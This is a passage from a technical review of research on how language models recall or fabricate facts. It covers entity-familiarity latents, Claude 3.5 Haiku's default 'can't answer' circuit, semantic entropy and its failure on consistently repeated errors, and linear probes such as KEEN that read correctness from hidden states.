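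Ferrando and colleagues compared how the known-entity and unknown-entity latents affected attention with the effects of ten random latents. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but only one did in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B reduced it significantly more than nine did.

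This is the most direct link between the latents and recall. If an unfamiliar name makes these heads attend less to the name, they add less information about the subject, and the generic pathway has more influence on the answer. But attention to the name shows only that a head is reading from that position, not whether the position holds the requested fact.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs made up of 30 million features, which are similar to latents. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features strengthen or weaken one another and the output. The graph describes the replacement rather than Haiku itself, so they tested its predictions by changing the same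 features in Haiku.

The main example is an unknown person called Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. In the chat format, its output is an apology that it can find no record of him. The graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing routes. Features related to sport make the names of sports more likely, much like the heads that respond to the relation in Chughtai and colleagues' work. A group of "can't answer" features makes the apology more likely, and this route is stronger.

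The model refuses by default because features that fire on almost any chat prompt directly activate the "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features strengthen this refusal. They also seem to activate whenever a name appears, because the name's separate tokens and a general feature for first names activate them.

For Michael Jordan, the default gives way. Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The circuit works as follows:

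1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. A familiar name activates the "known entity" and "known answer" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. The model gives whatever answer its other pathways favour.

The last step doesn't require the answer to be a stored fact. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The intervention removed the refusal without giving the model any information about Batkin, and the pathway that supplies the names of sports produced the answer. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", although its weights still held the answer.

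Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most interventions had an interesting effect only at strengths well above the features' natural values, which suggests to them that they have found only part of the mechanism. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show whether a familiar name changes attention, where Ferrando and colleagues saw an effect.

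Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its priorities away from accounts of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had long worked mainly towards a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. In the year to December 2026, it turned more to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because it needed to find out why models misbehave, and partly out of concern that what models write will reveal less of their reasoning.

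### A familiar name and a missing fact

The default refusal can fail without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

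In the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features identified earlier were active, and the "can't answer" features produced the refusal. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these "known answer" features, the model eventually refused. The model probably answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it could not recall a paper he had written.

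This error is hard to count as either recalled or invented. The model probably drew on a learned association between Karpathy and deep learning, and then on the fame of a paper in that field. Cheang and colleagues would probably class it as an associated hallucination, although Lindsey and colleagues didn't apply the Cheang test. A detector based on the "known" features would have classified the answer as recalled.

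The features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so their strength might reflect how much the model knows about a person. Two prompts aren't enough to tell, because the questions also differ in topic and in the kind of answer they require. The strength could instead track the fame of the name or something else. To use it as a measure of knowledge, researchers would need many names for which they already know how much the model has stored, and they lack that information.

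### Forced values and natural ones

Both studies changed behaviour by pushing features far from their usual values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, kept the latents that Ferrando and colleagues found within the range of values that real questions produce, and tested whether Gemma 2 2B still relies on them. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a latent's value from one question into the other. They then calculated how much of the natural difference in refusals between the two questions the copied value reproduced.

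Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones. The natural difference is 50 percentage points. If copying the latent's "unknown" value into the questions about known entities raises refusals to 15%, it transfers 5 of those 50 points, or 10% of the difference.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect of the unknown-entity latent, but refusals rose only when they pushed the latent beyond its natural range. Values within that range barely changed refusals. Copying the natural values of either latent transferred only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown entities. The same tests detected an effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so they were sensitive enough to find one.

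In another experiment, some questions named an entity by its common name and others named the same entity by a rare alias. The model answered more accurately with the common name. Copying the known-entity latent's value from the common-name version into the alias version did not bring back the extra accuracy, so this latent alone does not account for the better recall.

These results are compatible with the fall in refusals after Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights. Their edit stopped every component from writing along the direction, at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed a value at one place. The model may spread the same information over many layers and positions. It may also represent the distinction between known and unknown entities in a way that a single latent captures poorly.

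Che and Li tested the second possibility with a broader direction, found by subtracting the average hidden state for known entities from the average for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value into questions about known entities transferred much of the refusal behaviour, but removing it from questions about unknown entities had little effect, which would make sense if other components carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had a stronger effect than copying, as expected if the direction works only together with other components. The distinction between known and unknown entities therefore seems to affect refusals in both models, but no single number fully represents it.

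Kazei found an even clearer separation between refusal and knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its cutoff. It refused none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got most of them wrong. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals, rather than the model's uncertainty.

He then looked for a direction that controls refusal. Pushing the model's hidden states along any of three candidate directions made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these openings continued as real refusals. The proportion was the same when he forced the model to begin with the same words and left its hidden states alone. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. The direction appears to control how the response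 opens and to have little effect on which facts are available to the model.

Kazei also searched for a feature that marks fabrication and found no concentrated one in Qwen3-1.7B. When that model fabricates, it looks like it is answering in the ordinary way but without the fact it needs. This result comes from one small model and one set of autoencoders, but it agrees with the Batkin experiment, in which the model invented a sport once nothing stopped it from answering. If the result holds more widely, a detector would have to infer fabrication from the absence of support for an answer, which is harder than detecting a signal that accompanies fabrication.

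A model can also register an unfamiliar name without refusing. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates fake entities from real ones but pushes the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was already about 99% certain to begin its answer by repeating the first part of the name. The rest of the hidden state was typically about twelve times as large as the component that distinguished the fake entity. By contrast, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the newer Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction could raise refusals to 100% for well-known entities and lower them to zero for unknown ones.

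### From a gate to a share

A signal can be a good measure even if the model never uses it. The Norlandia direction, for example, would help an outside observer tell whether a country is real. The results of Che and Li therefore weaken the claim that these latents control refusal, but they don't show that the latents are poor detectors, and estimating the ratio of recalled to made-up output depends on what the latents detect.

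These features detect properties of a name, but measuring how much of an output is recalled requires counting claims. Suppose a model writes a biography of Karpathy with 20 claims. The features give the same reading for his name at the start whether the model goes on to recall all 20 or invents 12 of them. They could fire differently at later mentions of the name, but neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues tested whether such differences track which claims the model recalls.

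The labels used to find the latents are also too coarse. The films in the Wikidata set have six kinds of attribute, including director, release date, genre and cast. A film counts as known if the model gets two of them right, so for a known film with all six, the share of right answers could be from 33% to 100%. Ferrando and colleagues scored latents by whether they fired, not by how strongly, so a latent could get a perfect separation score without showing where in that range a film lies.

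The check on recent songs shows that counting latent firings gives different estimates depending on which latent is used. The models should have no stored facts about these songs, so the share of unknown ones should be close to 100%. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent flags 53% of them. Counting every song on which the known-entity latent doesn't fire as unknown gives 94%. In Llama, the two estimates are 76% and about 87%. Even before anyone asks the models about the songs, the choice of latent changes the result by 41 percentage points in Gemma and about 11 in Llama.

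How often a model refuses also affects how much of its output is invented, so two models with equal knowledge can have different ratios of recalled to invented answers. In Kazei's test, Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, so 63% of its answers were wrong. If an intervention turned all 147 of its refusals into wrong answers, that figure would rise to 70%, even though the model would have stored the same facts.

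Familiarity may still help predict the answer share over a large set of questions, because models tend to know more about the names they recognise. But *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which examines Polish-language models, finds that a model can be familiar with a name and still be unreliable on the facts about it, as in the Karpathy answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal more closely tied to whether a particular answer is right. They used chat models, left out the questions that the models refused, and compared latents on right and wrong answers. They read the activations at a marker just before the answer, where information about the whole question may collect. In Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2, one latent distinguished right from wrong answers about films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it fires on statements that information is missing,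 for example that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that a medical condition has not been disclosed.

This latent reached an AUROC of 0.732. With a threshold set on separate data, its F1 score was 0.72. F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of errors it flags, and it depends on how common errors are. If 56% of the answers were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would also score 0.72. The latent signals error rather than missing support, so even a much higher AUROC would not show that it separates recalled answers from invented ones.

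## What does semantic entropy measure, and can it be read from hidden states?

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. A model that has stored the answer should keep giving it, while a model that is making one up may answer differently each time. Researchers can estimate semantic entropy from the outputs alone, without reading the model's activations, but a probe can also partly predict it from one hidden state.

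### From sampled answers to a number

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Sampling.** The model answers the same question several times. The program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers can differ.
2. **Grouping.** Another language model compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which means that neither could be true without the other. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
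3. **Entropy.** The researchers estimate the probability p of each group and add up p log p over all the groups, with the sign reversed:

H = −Σ p log p

In the simplest version, p is the share of samples that fall into the group. Suppose we ask a model ten times where a singer was born, and it answers Lyon seven times, Nantes twice and Lille once. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers are Lyon, there is one group with p = 1, and H is 0 whether or not the singer was born there. Ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Because the maximum depends on the number of samples, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides H by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1.

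Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives three answers about the capital of France with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two form one group and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the automatic comparison was right for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

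A small sample can also miss real variation. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, ten samples will still all match about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero.

### What "confabulation" meant in 2024

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their definition excludes errors a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception or has a systematic flaw in its reasoning.

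"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and mathematical word problems. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers to compute the semantic entropy, then used it to predict whether a separate answer, generated with almost no randomness, was wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe trained on right and wrong answers.

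These figures count every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method can't detect. The probe could in principle detect those too, yet it did worse than the method, so Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a main category of the models' errors. That inference is shaky because the probe may have been poor. Each dataset supplied only 400 examples to train it on hidden states of several thousand numbers.

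One of their examples shows how the grouping can go wrong. They asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples answered 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

The method can also score individual claims in a longer text, which is necessary for any estimate of the text share. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy across a claim's questions separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

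### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Sampling ten answers to a question takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. To avoid this, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. To label the training questions, they computed the semantic entropy of ten samples for each one, then split the questions at the cut-off that made entropy within each class as uniform as possible. Training the probes doesn't require correct answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

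The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, with questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open. Probes that read the hidden state near the end of a short answer predicted the entropy class with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes that read the hidden state at the last token of the question did only slightly worse, so information about how much the answers would vary is already present before the model begins to answer.

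The probe for Llama 2 7B scored very well on BioASQ, the biomedical set, even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues believe this is largely because the probe could detect yes-or-no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they tend to have low entropy because their answers can form only a few groups.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes track entropy itself. The researchers added a passage to each TriviaQA question that made the answer easy to find. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had not been trained on questions with passages, but the probability it assigned to high entropy also fell.

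The researchers also tested how well the probes predict wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. On the kinds of questions used in training, the correctness probes did better in most layers of Llama 2 7B, but across all the models the two kinds of probe were about equal, with average differences ranging from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the entropy probes to 2.0 points against them. When they trained both on three sets of questions and tested them on the fourth, the entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

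Kossen and colleagues found that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness. They suggest that entropy is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. They also say that correctness probes may learn which topics in the training questions the model handles well, which would help little with other questions.

However, an entropy probe has the same limits as its labels. If a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, that answer gets the same low-entropy label as a fact the model recalls. Even a perfectly trained probe would give both the same score.

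### Errors that repeat in every sample

Common misconceptions are the clearest example of stable errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Average semantic entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060). It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.58, while probes on the hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92.

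Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors repeated across samples are at least as common in larger models, and that four common kinds of detector have clear trouble detecting them. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that high-confidence false answers are harder to remove than other hallucinations.

A model can also repeat a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after an irrelevant introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. They measured certainty by semantic entropy and by two scores based on the first token's probability. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated the resulting wrong answers from right ones.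 Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classified as certain.

Random noise would also put some errors above a threshold, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same errors recurred under a different introduction, a story about two students taking a test. With semantic entropy as the measure, the two sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 7% to 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlap is modest but well above chance. However, the story has a weaker student answer the questions and mentions that he needs only half of them right to pass, so a model might answer wrongly to play the part, a problem the child's request doesn't have.

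These percentages don't describe errors in general, because Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out questions on which the model firmly holds a false answer, and those should produce even more stable errors. But the cases they included are important for measuring recall, because the model answered consistently without recalling the right fact, even though its weights held it.

In long texts, a model's earlier mistakes may lower the semantic entropy of later ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long answers, and used Claude with web search to find the unsupported claims. These claims often came in runs. The first claim in a run had an average semantic entropy between 0.26 and 0.37, depending on the model, and the claims that followed it had 28% to 34% less. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times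 as common (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti argues that once an invented claim is in the text, the model continues from it with renewed confidence. For instance, an invented birthplace might make one particular school the obvious next detail.

The follow-on claims had lower entropy, but not zero, so Chakrabarti goes too far in calling the detector blind to them. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how many follow-on claims a detector would miss. The ratio of follow-on claims to first ones was also smaller in the larger models, falling from about six to one at 0.6 billion parameters to about two to one at 8 billion.

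### Does the kind of error explain when the method fails?

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sorted errors by apparent cause. A model with *missing knowledge* has no settled answer, and one with *wrong knowledge* has learned a false answer. In *distraction by context*, the model has the right fact, but something in the prompt leads it to another answer. In *unstable inference*, several lines of reasoning are about equally likely, so the answer changes from sample to sample. They assigned each error to one class by testing the model's knowledge separately and by repeating the question.

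Semantic entropy should do best when the cause is missing knowledge or unstable inference, because both make answers vary. The table shows the shares of the four causes alongside semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. ScientistQA is Hu and colleagues' set of questions about similar scientists, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP tests reasoning about a passage.

| Questions | Missing knowledge | Unstable inference | Wrong knowledge | Distraction by context | AUROC of semantic entropy |
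|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA | 43.0% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 34.7% | 0.528 |
| GSM8K | 21.0% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 47.1% | 0.503 |
| TriviaQA | 37.4% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 0.708 |
| DROP | 24.0% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 57.0% | 0.752 |

The results are nearly the opposite of the prediction. Missing knowledge and unstable inference together account for 58% of the errors on ScientistQA, where semantic entropy is barely better than guessing, but only 34% on DROP, where it performs best. Tong and colleagues warn that their rules for assigning errors differ between the datasets, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

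The form of the answers may matter more than the cause of the error. ScientistQA offers two candidates, so a model that picks each equally often is right half the time, and high entropy is then a poor sign of error. On GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT, which also compares sampled answers, reached 0.790. The model's solutions evidently varied in an informative way, and the semantic entropy calculation probably lost that information.

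### Errors that survive rewording

Sampling repeats a question in the same words. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 paraphrases of each factual question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. They call a wrong answer a *semantic illusion* if any variation produces the right answer, and a *confabulation* if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels.

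This definition of "confabulation" conflicts with the one used by Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The two definitions apply to the possible patterns of answers as follows.

| Answers over repeated attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, but different each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
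| The same wrong answer each time | Excluded | Confabulation |

Some papers still use the older meaning, for example *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. A detector that works well on "confabulations" may therefore be good or bad at finding stable errors, depending on which definition its developers used.

By the newer definitions, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once and never found the right answer. When an added instruction invited the model to admit when it didn't know, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would admit ignorance at least once if invited, which suggests missing knowledge more than firm false beliefs.

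One right answer among many attempts is weak evidence that a model had stored the fact and failed to recall it the other times. If a blind guess is right 5% of the time, ten independent guesses will include a right one 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues treat the knowledge behind semantic illusions as accessible, but for the typical illusion, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer. Although they verified that the paraphrases contained no hints, the model could still have guessed correctly by luck.

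Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about a third of both kinds of error, confabulations and semantic illusions, under the original instructions. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", they missed half of the remaining confabulations, though the rate varied widely among detectors. Contrary to the general pattern, detectors that read internal states found confabulations more often than semantic illusions. An error that looks stable in the model's output may therefore still be detectable in its activations.

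### Better estimates and additional signals

One response to these problems is to estimate the entropy more efficiently. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrow it with each sample. They also use the probability of each sampled sentence. If the model gives "It's Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning Paris must have at least that probability, so even one sample can show that the entropy is low. Their method stops sampling once the estimate is certain enough. It matched the original method's AUROC with 59% of the samples. But it still estimates semantic entropy, which is zero for an error that the model always repeats.

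Another remedy is to replace the groups with degrees of similarity, so that two answers can count as partly different. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Tokens to Semantics* and also computed a token-level score from the token probabilities in each sampled answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* justifies adding such a score on the grounds that a model can repeat a wrong answer in every sample while giving its tokens fairly low probabilities. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4.

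| Task | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory questions | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
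| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Standard semantic entropy does far worse here than in the 2024 tests, though the questions and the grouping method also differ. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the wrong answers came from questions whose samples all fell into one group. The 99% figure is for the financial summaries, and it probably overstates how often the model repeated itself. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of vectors that represent whole texts, and two summaries that differ only in a company's name can have nearly identical vectors. The rise from 0.492 to 0.750 with graded similarity suggests that the samples did differ but were grouped together anyway.

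Token-level scores catch some of the other cases, but among the wrong answers whose samples formed a single group, 21% to 56% had lower token-level uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Classifiers that combined both kinds of signal gave the best result in nearly half of the combinations of model and dataset. But they need labelled training data, and the best method never beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. All these scores would miss an error that the model repeats with the same meaning across samples and with high probability on every token. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better results from a probe that also uses a second model, which adds information missing from the first model's outputs.

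### What high and low entropy imply about recall

High entropy means that the question and the weights together don't determine a single answer. For a question with one right answer, this is good evidence that the model isn't firmly recalling it. But the model may still have stored the answer, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models can store facts they rarely produce. High entropy therefore doesn't establish a lack of knowledge, although Farquhar and colleagues attribute high-entropy answers to one. The singer's birthplace could be in the weights even though only seven of the ten samples were right.

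When a question has several right answers, a model's answers can have high entropy even if it recalls them all perfectly. A model asked to name one of the Beatles could recall all four equally well and name each a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.39. If a model guesses blindly on a yes-or-no question, the entropy can't exceed 0.69. A cut-off at 1 would therefore classify the recalled Beatles answers as fabricated and the blind guess as recalled.

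Low entropy shows that the answer is stable across random seeds, but not why. The answer could come from a stored fact, a false association such as the one between Australia and Sydney, a guess based on the form of a name, or something the model made up earlier in the same text. In Kossen and colleagues' experiment with added passages, entropy fell because the model could read the answer in the prompt and didn't need to recall it.

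Consistent fabrications can make the measured share of made-up answers much too low. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each have one right answer. It recalls 60 answers, invents 25 that vary from sample to sample, and invents 15 from cues that lead it to the same answer every time. The true share of fabricated answers is 40%, but even a detector that measured semantic entropy perfectly would report 25%.

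## What can trained probes read from the activations?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can in principle detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because its labels come from checking answers against the facts, whereas semantic entropy only compares the model's answers with one another. But someone has to check thousands of answers to train the probe, and it may learn anything in the activations that correlates with right answers instead of correctness itself.

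### Building a probe

Researchers run the model on many questions, save one hidden state h per answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then search for weights w and a constant b that make this formula predict the marks:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the fit gave weights of 0.8 and 0.5 with b = −0.6. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the sigmoid function turns it into p = 0.62. The fit minimises a loss of −ln p for each right answer and −ln(1 − p) for each wrong one, so the loss here is 0.48 if the answer was right and 0.97 if wrong.

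A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so the formula can fit a few hundred answers almost perfectly by accident. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used up to 10,000 training answers per dataset and penalised large weights. They also had to choose a layer and a token. A 32-layer model that writes 50 tokens produces 1,600 hidden states, and some will predict correctness well by luck, so they chose the layer using one set of answers and measured the AUROC on another.

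A probe's good score on held-out answers may come from the wording of the questions, as in Kazei's test, where the question text alone revealed the period. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) controls for this with a classifier that uses only word frequencies and text lengths. The classifier reached AUROCs of just 0.56 to 0.59 on the three properties that the probes had to predict, so the wording explains little in that experiment, but each new set of questions needs its own check.

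### Predicting success before the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters an extra output for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model's sampled answers would be right. They fine-tuned the model itself, so this was not a probe on fixed activations. After training on trivia, P(IK) also helped to separate solvable from unsolvable problems in mathematics and code, but it was poorly calibrated there. It rose when a document containing the answer was added to the prompt, so it predicts success whatever the source of the answer, including text the model can read.

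The output might also measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different training data. Each predicted its own results only slightly better than the other's, which suggests that part of the signal is specific to the model.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) read the hidden states of a fixed model instead. Their probe, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a topic left out of training. The method is still in use. Ye and colleagues applied it to their multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and taking the one with the highest score. In both cases the model processes a statement that someone else supplied,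 so SAPLMA can't be detecting a trace of the model recalling the statement while writing it.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, came closest to predicting the share of output that is recalled. Their probe, KEEN, needs only a subject's name. They put the name into the prompt "This document describes …" and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. They trained KEEN to predict the fraction of questions about the subject that the model answered correctly. For example, that fraction was 0.67 for Pythia 12B on 12 questions about George Washington.

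On new subjects, the predictions correlated with the measured fractions at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. The measured fractions are noisy because each subject had only about five questions on average. If a model would answer half of all possible questions about someone, its score on five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so even a perfect probe would fall well short of a correlation of 1.

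Gottesman and Geva also trained KEEN to predict, before the model writes a biography, what share of the biography's claims Wikipedia will support. This is nearly the text share, except that it counts lucky guesses as successes. The predictions correlated with the measured share at 0.66 to 0.77, so they accounted for roughly 44% to 59% of the variation between biographies.

KEEN's success may partly reflect how famous the subjects are. Raw Wikipedia page views, a measure of fame, correlated with question accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. But when the researchers used a logarithm of the views, with thresholds, the correlation for Vicuna 13B's biographies rose to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. Page views worked about as well as the activations in that test, while KEEN did better in the others.

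A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the score depends on stored knowledge. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the trained subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18, with the probe unchanged. Accuracy on other subjects fell, while their scores hardly moved. They picked 85 of these other subjects whose accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 without a drop in their scores. When they copied each subject's hidden states from a middle layer into the next-to-last layer, average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its old level. The facts were still in the model, but its later layers had kept them from reaching the output.

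That result both supports and limits the use of KEEN to estimate the ratio of recalled to invented text. KEEN responds to what the weights hold, as a measure of stored knowledge should, but it therefore overstates how much the model will actually recall. Its scores are also too high for little-known subjects and too low for well-known ones. KEEN gives only one score per name, and Gottesman and Geva point out that predicting a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon doesn't reveal whether it can name his military academy.

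### The signal at the answer itself

A probe can assess a particular answer only if it reads the activations after the model has begun to write that answer. Most earlier work used the last token of the response. Orgad and colleagues suspected this was the wrong place, because a chat model tends to surround its answer with other words. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They call such words the exact answer tokens, and used a language model to find them where simple matching failed.

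They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions, on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions (Winobias), and on mathematics. The last row uses only the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, without a probe.

| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
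|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The signal that probes read is already strong just after the question, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the exact answer. Moving the probe from the last token to the answer helped least on trivia with Llama 3, the case that matters most for recall, where it added only 0.02.

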